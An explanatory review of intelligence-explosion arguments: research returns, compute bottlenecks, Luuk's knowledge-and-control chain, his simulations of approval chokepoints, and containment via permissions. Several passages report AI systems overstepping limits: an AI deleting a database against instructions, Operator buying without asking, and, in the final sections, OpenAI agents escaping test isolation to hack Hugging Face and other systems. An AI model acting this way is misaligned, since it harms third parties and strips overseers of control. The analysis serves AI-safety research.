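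Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet entered a self-sustaining acceleration. They think even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, put the gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, so the figure for the newest models could be higher than the average since early 2025.

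The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the estimated 9%. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, but the published estimates they list also include 2.5-fold and tenfold. With everything else unchanged, a 2.5-fold rate would raise the threshold to about 18%, while a tenfold rate would lower it to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. The calculation shows which quantities matter and suggests that AI research may be near the threshold, but it can't establish whether it has crossed it.

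If AI did all of the research, acceleration would depend only on whether the return to research was above 1, because doubling efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

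### Whether computing power would hold research back

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company with a million automated researchers and the same number of chips as before might have many more ideas but no way to test most of them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how far thinking can replace computing power. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period compared with researchers' time, and they estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how far the companies shifted their spending in response. An elasticity above 1 means that one input can largely stand in for the other, while an elasticity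 below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other, like cars and drivers.

Their two models gave opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The answers differ because the largest AI models grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper.

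If the elasticity is above 1, software alone could drive an explosion, provided that the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below 1, an explosion requires the direct loop to exceed 1 without any help from AI. That would mean human researchers could set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which of the two models is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company's research computing power was always one-third of its training computing power. In the model that counts experiments, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took about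 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year. The two figures may define research differently, but the share is poorly known and could have changed over the decade, which would distort the results from both models.

The most useful evidence would show whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they do, automated researchers could test many ideas with little computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases and might learn to do it better, but call the evidence on computing power mixed. Besides chips, time and text could also limit progress. A training run can take three months or more, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers now get around the shortage of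 text by letting models learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers.

### Better researchers and more of them

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a strong effect at one step can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Tadepalli argues that progress in capability and progress in efficiency cannot make up for each other in this way. In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

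Simpler models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. If AI could do only the easier tasks, running more copies would soon stop helping, because people would still have to do the harder ones at human speed. If AI learned to do nearly everything but took no less computing power to run, the company would have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

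Each kind of progress therefore has its own return to research, and both returns must be above 1. In recent years, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the process going. Tadepalli derives the capability return, 3.45, partly from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete.

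Both central estimates pass the test, but they are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, which is a firmer result. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

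Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so an elasticity close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, could prevent an explosion that Tadepalli's figures allow. Full automation or superhuman judgement about what to research could each make an explosion more likely, but the model leaves out the first and treats the second only as a gain in efficiency.

### How much of the research AI already does

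Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company has since introduced an R&D Automation Index, which covers research and development more broadly. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work has reached AL5.

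Anthropic derived the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risk. OpenAI reported a different sign of the same trend in July 2026, when it said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold over six months. That figure does not show how large the share was at the start or end of that period.

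The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the project would take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the working time. The real effect could be greater, because AI also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

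AI systems have had mixed results in tests of their research ability. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people continued to find more. This was a single run on one task. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, but that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

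Choosing what to work on is another obstacle. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them concern systems that improve against a fixed, external standard. Such systems improve most where a reliable tool, such as a mathematical proof checker, can verify their results. No comparable check exists for the choice of research problem, so people still make that choice.

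Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They base this judgment on Cunningham and colleagues' study, so it isn't independent support for that study's findings.

### Limiting intelligence itself

If AI research might become self-sustaining, governments could try to limit how intelligent AI systems become, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model or by banning superintelligence. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to "pace and constrain scale-ups of automated AI R&D", though they do not ask for a ban. Their proposals include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to pause particular research in data centres.

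They argue that a rapid acceleration would leave society too little time to adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. As people did less of the research, they would also lose the expertise and opportunities to notice when something had gone wrong. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." They accept that limits have drawbacks, including delayed benefits and the danger that a government might hold back every company except one it favoured.

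A cap on training computing power would not necessarily prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition needs no growth in computing power. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the cap could achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much computing power when the cap began, so the cap would have to keep falling to offset the gains. A cap would work much better if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right and research stalls without larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss some evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped mainly in very large models, which suggests a cap would be more effective. But researchers may have found these improvements because they had more and more chips, and under a cap they might look for methods that suit smaller models.

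Tadepalli suggests that a government wishing to slow AI progress should limit efficiency instead. On Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion, however fast capability improved. A regulator would struggle to enforce such a limit, though, because estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

Luuk opposes making intelligence the main target of intervention, although less intelligent systems made much slower progress in all of his simulations. He argues that if the take-off is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system improves itself. If it is slow enough for people to step in, they also have time, in his view, to restrict what the system knows and can do.

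The argument about a fast take-off does not apply to limits set before training, because a cap on a training run takes effect before there is any running system to restrain. Luuk concludes that containment has to be in place before a fast take-off, and a training cap can meet that requirement just as well as restricted permissions can. The argument about a slow take-off shows only that other limits would also be available. It gives no reason to prefer them, and a government could use them alongside a training cap.

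Luuk's other objections apply to limits before training. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argues that a deliberately weakened system is less useful, and that a developer elsewhere could still set off the explosion with an unrestricted one. A cap would therefore have to apply to every developer able to exceed it, and inspectors would need a way to check compliance. Restrictions on access face similar pressure because, as Luuk concedes, companies have commercial reasons to give their systems broad permissions.

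Chan and colleagues note that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, so a system that was within the cap when training ended might later exceed it. A cap also does not prevent harms that require little intelligence.

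## Whether intelligence can make up for missing knowledge

A superintelligent system can still lack knowledge it would need to cause a catastrophe. Luuk's chain leads to a fast catastrophe only if the system knows enough from the start (T2a) or learns the rest within a couple of weeks (T3a). Luuk argues that if the missing knowledge is about the physical world, no amount of intelligence would let the system learn it that quickly, because experiments take time. He expects the competence of a superintelligent system to grow like "an explosion in slow motion".

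### Intelligence at a fixed level of knowledge

Luuk turns his definition of intelligence into a score by which he can compare two systems with the same knowledge and computing power. Each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses for a task, and an agreed test accepts or rejects each one. The score for the task is

Score = total weight of the accepted hypotheses ÷ total weight of all the hypotheses

where a hypothesis has at least as much weight as any that comes below it on the list. Suppose each system makes three proposals for a longer-lasting battery, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A system whose first and third proposals pass the test scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, while one whose last proposal alone passes scores 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. The more intelligent system is the one with the higher average score over many tasks from an agreed set.

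A system that starts out with internet access can also read the web. Luuk counts a proposition as knowledge only after it has passed a test, and as a belief until then, however good the reasons for it.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) comes close to testing intelligence by this definition. It took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which reflected what the laboratories had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose it, so by Luuk's definition they were short of intelligence. However, a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one,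 so an agent may have lost marks for a different good idea.

### How much time intelligence saves

To work out how much faster a more intelligent system would learn, Luuk reduces intelligence to one number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to an improvement. With probability β the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

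β + (1 − β) × *r*

The average number of tests it needs before it finds one is 1 divided by this chance. If every test takes the same time, an agent with intelligence β₁ is faster than an agent with intelligence β₂ by the ratio

*M* = [β₁ + (1 − β₁) × *r*] ÷ [β₂ + (1 − β₂) × *r*]

Luuk calls an agent with a β of 0.9 superintelligent and one with a β of 0.1 regular. Their chances of success on each test depend on how many hypotheses are productive:

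| Productive hypotheses | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 90.5% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 10% | 90% | 9 |

When half the hypotheses are productive, guessing works well and intelligence adds little. As productive hypotheses become rarer, guessing stops working and *M* rises toward 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which is the maximum for these two agents. When 5% are productive, the regular agent needs about seven tests to find a productive hypothesis and the superintelligent agent needs 1.1, but each test takes both agents the same amount of time.

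### The simulation

Luuk checked this reasoning with a simulation in which agents search for improvements among 100 hypotheses about the world. He used an NK landscape, a model in which the value of accepting one hypothesis depends on which others the agent has already accepted. A hypothesis may also have prerequisites. For instance, an agent cannot test the right dose of a drug before it has found the drug. In most scenarios Luuk added dead ends, which take time to test and never lead to anything.

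He ran six scenarios with agents at five levels of intelligence, from almost random choice (a β of 0.0009) to perfect choice (a β of 1), and repeated each combination 100 times. Two of the scenarios add approval delays, which concern control. The other four gave these average times for an agent to make every improvement open to it:

| Scenario | Known at the start | Dead ends per real hypothesis | Time per test | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Ratio |
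|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

The superintelligent agent was about nine times as fast as the regular one in both the digital and the physical scenario, but took 93 times as long in the physical scenario as in the digital one. Most of that difference comes from Luuk's decision to make each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one.

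The units have no fixed length either. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent finished in 979 units, slightly less than the time for ten tests in a row. That would be just under ten days if a test took a day, which is fast by Luuk's definition, but almost ten months if a test took a month. So T3a can hold even for physical knowledge if the decisive tests are short and few of them have to wait for earlier results. The simulation can't show how often that is true. Its agents made only 9 to 12 discoveries on average, and a real weapon or material might need far more or far fewer.

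### A large advantage or a short search

The first two scenarios differ only in whether there are dead ends, and Luuk thinks they expose a dilemma for people who predict a fast catastrophe. Without dead ends, the work is easy for both agents, and the superintelligent one is less than twice as fast, taking 12 units to the regular agent's 22. With them, it is 7.5 times as fast, almost entirely because the regular agent slows to 98 units while the superintelligent one takes 13. A large advantage therefore appears only where the search is hard, and in the physical sciences a hard search usually involves slow tests as well.

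But a catastrophe can be fast without a large advantage, because 12 quick tests take little time whether or not a less intelligent system would have needed 22. The dilemma counts only against the narrower claim that the catastrophe would be fast because of superintelligence. Luuk accepts that even this claim can hold in the digital case, where a hard search can still be quick.

### The ceiling and the floor

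The ceiling of 9 depends on setting the regular agent's β to 0.1. The ceiling is 1,000 against the nearly random agent, and in the physical scenario the superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast. There is no ceiling against an agent with a β of zero. If one hypothesis in a million were productive, *M* would be about 900,000.

Luuk offers no evidence that a β of 0.1 describes a human scientist. This value means the regular agent finds the best available hypothesis one time in ten, however many there are. Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and no chemist picks the best of those one time in ten. If human β falls towards zero as a field gets harder, a superintelligent system's advantage in the hardest fields could be far greater than nine. Luuk's claim that the ceiling does not depend on the problem's complexity is true only because he holds β constant.

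His argument for slow progress depends more on the minimum time required than on this ceiling. Even a perfect agent has to confirm each necessary discovery, so it needs at least the number of discoveries multiplied by the time per test. A more intelligent system might reduce this minimum in two ways that the simulation excludes.

An advanced AI might find faster ways to test hypotheses. Luuk replies that a new testing method is itself a hypothesis, which somebody has to check against known results at the old, slower speed. He concedes that later tests could then be much faster, and that his simulation leaves out this speedup.

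An advanced AI might also learn more from each test. In the simulation, a test gives a yes or no about a single hypothesis, but a real experiment can bear on many at once. The ceiling assumes one test for each hypothesis, so a system whose experiments each settled ten would need only about a tenth as many as Luuk's perfect agent. Luuk thinks this would save only a constant factor, which the ceiling already covers, but the ceiling does not allow for experiments that settle several hypotheses at once.

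### Knowledge from reasoning alone

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from little or no evidence. Luuk answers that even discoveries that began as pure reasoning became knowledge only when experiments confirmed them. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson, an elementary particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

By Luuk's definition this is true of every discovery in the physical sciences, since he doesn't count an untested belief as knowledge. But a system that set out to cause harm would only need a belief probable enough to act on, and the attack itself could be the test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having set off a complete one. Its designers did rely on years of laboratory measurements, which supports Luuk's view that reasoning has to start from experimental results. A system that would expose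 itself by failing would also have a strong reason to test first.

Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception, because a proof settles a question without an experiment. AI systems have improved at it very quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 98% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 88% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems. The problems have known answers, so these scores are evidence of reasoning ability, not of new discoveries. Luuk adds that a theorem gives nobody power until somebody builds something with it. That is an obstacle in engineering but a much smaller one in software, where an AI system could write and run the program itself.

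Tests of how well AI systems predict experiments bear more directly on Bostrom's claim. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu et al., 2026) asked AI agents to predict the hidden outcomes of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. It scored them by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one and 0 when the two are unrelated. On 100 public tasks, 13 combinations of model and software scored between 0.227 and 0.478. Predictions of this quality could help a laboratory decide what to test first, but they couldn't replace the tests.

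Even that help may be small when a laboratory can run only a few tests. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) describes a search among protein variants with a limited number of test results. When the data were divided at random, a search steered by Claude Opus 5 scored 0.590 on a scale based on rank correlation, compared with 0.603 for a search without its changes. These results come from present models, so they don't rule out that a superintelligent system could do much better.

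### Automated laboratories

If the need for experiments slows AI down, automating laboratories might reduce the delay. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the possibility that automated laboratories will let AI models produce experimental data and learn from it, so that a sophisticated group could explore dangerous designs much faster. Luuk replies that running many experiments at once doesn't shorten any one of them. A laboratory still has to wait for materials, for slow outcomes and for results that determine what to try next. He adds that a system needs extensive permissions and resources to run so many experiments, so the risk again depends on control over what the system can access.

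OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have tried this on a harmless problem, the cost of making a fluorescent protein. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The cost fell from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. An agent in Luuk's simulation tests one hypothesis at a time. If the robots had worked that way, fitting 36,000 tests into six months would have left about seven minutes for each. They avoided this limit by running thousands of experiments at the same time.

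The work still took six rounds over those six months, so GPT-5 could learn from new results only about once a month. A better laboratory might shorten the rounds, but robots can't speed up a chemical reaction. This supports Luuk's distinction, although his simulation understates how much an agent can test in each round.

The project also suggests that outside knowledge can make a large difference. The largest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to data analysis tools and the internet, including a paper by the team whose record it was trying to beat. But the scientists improved two of the ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reading. The scientists had also chosen the problem and set the limits of the search. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), two of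 Ginkgo's founders said that people still have to supply the right questions. The results had not been peer reviewed when the station reported on them.

### Whether the knowledge already exists

Slow experiments would matter much less if people already knew enough to cause a catastrophe and lacked only the intelligence to combine that knowledge. Luuk lists this among the views opposed to his own, citing the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If this view is right, T2a holds and T3 is no longer part of the chain. Luuk answers that safety would then depend even more on control. He adds that the published knowledge may be less complete than it looks, because some details are missing or unreliable and others are tacit, learned through practice rather than reading.

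Researchers have studied this question most closely in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Such a model might give a beginner everything they need except practice.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5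 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but a moderate one is quite possible.

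The trial also left out much of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps. The few successes with the internet alone are therefore weak evidence that public knowledge is enough.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that the participants lacked the kind of skill people pick up by watching. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) identified another cause in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a planning step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. They found that only 29 of them had gone on to use an approach that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice. The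 12 people who succeeded at the task were 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with those models. The AI company Reflection has begun one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but has so far published only a small trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan. Reflection concluded that neither its own Beam model nor a rival, Kimi K3, gave material help. But every participant used one of the two models, so the trial can't show how people would have done without AI.

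AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 beginners answered questions and did coding tasks related to biological risk. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites this result as a sign that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The contrast fits Luuk's division between digital and physical knowledge, though the two trials used different tasks and measures of success.

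None of these trials is close to the case in Luuk's chain. A superintelligent system might work with an experienced technician, who already has the practical skill that beginners lack.

### Removing knowledge from training data

A developer can try to make T2a false by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and strip out safeguards added after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) screened out text about dangerous biology before training a set of fairly small models. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and it kept the models from acquiring the knowledge used as a proxy for a biological threat.

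The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly the text of 2,500 books. That was more than ten times as much training as models with only the usual safeguards withstood. Screening therefore makes the knowledge slower and harder to restore, but someone with more text and time might still succeed.

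Retrieval is a simpler way to make up for missing knowledge. A model trained on screened data could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt, because the screening had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them. An AI agent with a web browser could look up the facts itself. Luuk's definition of accessible knowledge includes anything the agent can reach that way, so he recommends limits on retrieval as well as on training data. *Deep Ignorance* found that some protection could be added by also using a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it handles harmful material.

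A more intelligent model might also work out the missing facts from related ones that the screening left in, which is why Bostrom considers withholding information an unreliable check on a superintelligence. Experiments on small models can't establish how much a superintelligence could infer this way. If only an experiment can reveal the missing fact, Luuk's argument about delay still applies. But if somebody has already done the experiment and published the result, the model only needs to find it.

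## How knowledge becomes the power to act

An AI system that has worked out how to shut down a power grid still has to gain control of the switches. This step is T4 in Luuk's chain. A fast catastrophe requires the system to complete it within a couple of weeks (T4a). He argues that how quickly the system can do this depends largely on how people have built its surroundings.

### Context, affordances and permissions

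In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide an AI system's surroundings into three parts. They focus on surroundings because researchers have not agreed which abilities would let a system escape human oversight, or how strong those abilities would have to be. A company can decide what to connect a system to before those questions are settled.

- The deployment context is the job people give the system and the place where it does that job.
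- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or the means to run code.
- Permissions are the authorisations that determine what the system may do with its affordances.

An army might use an AI system to transcribe old documents or to help select targets. Stix and colleagues regard only the targeting as a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would do severe harm and, because of complexity or lack of time, would be likely to spread before anyone could respond. Their initial list is critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

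To publish on a social media site, an AI system needs both access to the site and permission to post. But withholding permission limits a system only if something enforces the restriction. In one case that Stix and colleagues describe, an AI system deleted an entire database although it had instructions not to change the code. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. Both systems had the technical means to act, and the instruction and the training were not enough to stop them.

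Luuk's definition of control covers only actions that a system is both permitted and able to carry out. It leaves out forbidden actions that the system could take anyway, which should also count when judging how dangerous the system is.

### One model in two jobs

Suppose an electricity company uses the same AI model for two jobs:

| | Customer-service chatbot | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers questions about bills on a website | Balances supply and demand from a control centre |
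| Affordances | A chat window and the billing database | Sensor readings and remote switches at 200 substations |
| Permissions | Read the account of the customer in the chat | Open or close any switch without approval |
| A serious error | A customer pays the wrong amount | A city loses power |
| Time to put it right | Days | Minutes at most, before the failure spreads |

A test of the model's general ability would give the same result for both jobs. One job is more dangerous because of what the company has connected the model to and what it allows the model to do. The company could make the grid operator much safer without changing the model, for example by letting it operate only ten minor switches and requiring an engineer's approval for the rest. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a system only the permissions its task needs.

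Stix and colleagues also recommend listing every action that an affordance makes possible, including those unrelated to the task. If the company let the model open cloud computing accounts to store reports, the model might also be able to obtain more computing power or extend its own access.

Even the chatbot may cause harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that read-only access stops a system from changing a database directly, but its answers may still influence people or pass to other systems with wider permissions. If the chatbot sent summaries of customers' complaints to the grid operator, a false report of a fault could lead the operator to open a switch. An assessment therefore has to trace where the chatbot's output goes.

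Long tasks make it harder to decide where to put checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Sienicki and Sienicki cite, discusses agents that carry out longer sequences of actions with less oversight but remain unreliable at complex tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If an engineer approved the task only once, at the start, most of the mistakes would happen after that check.

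### What approval delays do in Luuk's simulation

A chokepoint is a step, such as independent approval, that an action must pass before it takes effect. Luuk added ten chokepoints to the digital and physical scenarios of his simulation, placing them at the discoveries that the most other discoveries depended on. Testing a hypothesis at a chokepoint took 20 times as long as usual in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

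| Scenario and agent | Time without chokepoints | Time with chokepoints | Added time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, superintelligent | 10.5 | 51.5 | 41 | 4.9 times |
| Digital, regular | 90.3 | 146 | 56 | 1.6 times |
| Physical, superintelligent | 979 | 1,846 | 867 | 1.9 times |
| Physical, regular | 8,753 | 10,093 | 1,340 | 1.2 times |

Luuk concludes that chokepoints affect superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, chokepoints reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He explains that the superintelligent agent does the quick tests first and leaves the chokepoints until the end, when it can do little but wait. The regular agent spends so much time on dead ends that the extra waiting is a smaller share of its total time.

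Chokepoints slow Luuk's superintelligent agent more in proportion, but the regular agent loses more time. For comparison, if one person drives to a border in an hour, another walks there in ten, and both queue for two hours, the driver's advantage shrinks from ten times to four, but the driver still crosses nine hours earlier. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finishes sooner than the regular agent does without them.

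For T4, the length of the delay matters more than the ratio between the agents. If a digital test took one second, each chokepoint would last 20 seconds and the superintelligent agent would finish everything in under a minute, which is still fast by Luuk's definition. A real approval process could take much longer, since a required one-day wait lasts a day however quickly the agent works.

In one respect, the simulation understates what a chokepoint can do. In the simulation, an agent always gets through after waiting, but a real engineer can refuse a request, or notice that something is wrong and raise the alarm.

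It also assumes that chokepoints cause delays "that no amount of intelligence can bypass", as Luuk puts it, so the results can't show whether a superintelligence would bypass them. If the superintelligent agent bypassed every chokepoint in the digital scenario and the regular agent bypassed none, their times would be 10.5 and 146. The superintelligent agent would be 14 times as fast, a larger advantage than it had with no chokepoints.

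### Whether every complex system has a fatal flaw

Some people would reject Luuk's assumption. They argue that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk concedes that if they are right, restricting control is ultimately futile and safety depends on giving AI systems safe goals. But he replies that superintelligence alone doesn't guarantee a successful attack. An attacker has to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders respond. Whether it can do so depends on the system under attack.

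Large programs tend to contain undiscovered flaws, which supports part of the objection. But a flaw in an electricity company's billing software gives an attacker access to the grid only if the two systems are connected. If a control requires a physical key, an attacker can't operate it through a software flaw alone, but might deceive the person who holds the key.

The argument also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose each attempt to break in has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, and otherwise no effect. The attacker's chance of succeeding before it is caught is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. If greater intelligence raised the chance of success per attempt to 10%, the overall chance would be 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or about 67%. Without detection, even the weaker attacker would eventually get in. These figures are invented, but they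 show that a superintelligence could be very dangerous even if not every system has a flaw, and that defenders can gain a lot from noticing failed attempts.

Luuk accepts that restrictions on control fail if an agent gets past them and acts before anyone can respond. He considers this typical of purely digital systems, such as those that transfer money at machine speed or let anyone with the right login reconfigure a company's cloud computing. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people.

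### The break-ins of 2026

Current AI systems have already broken through boundaries that their developers relied on. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. It relied on isolation to keep the agents inside the test environment, but the isolation failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

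OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, so the attack differs from Luuk's chain, which involves a single system.

In August, OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But network isolation failed again on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

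Other admissions followed the July break-in, including one that OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Stix and colleagues reserve that term for harm that is serious on a national scale and hard to stop, and call an incident a "deviation" if it does limited harm and people can easily contain it. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of their severity.

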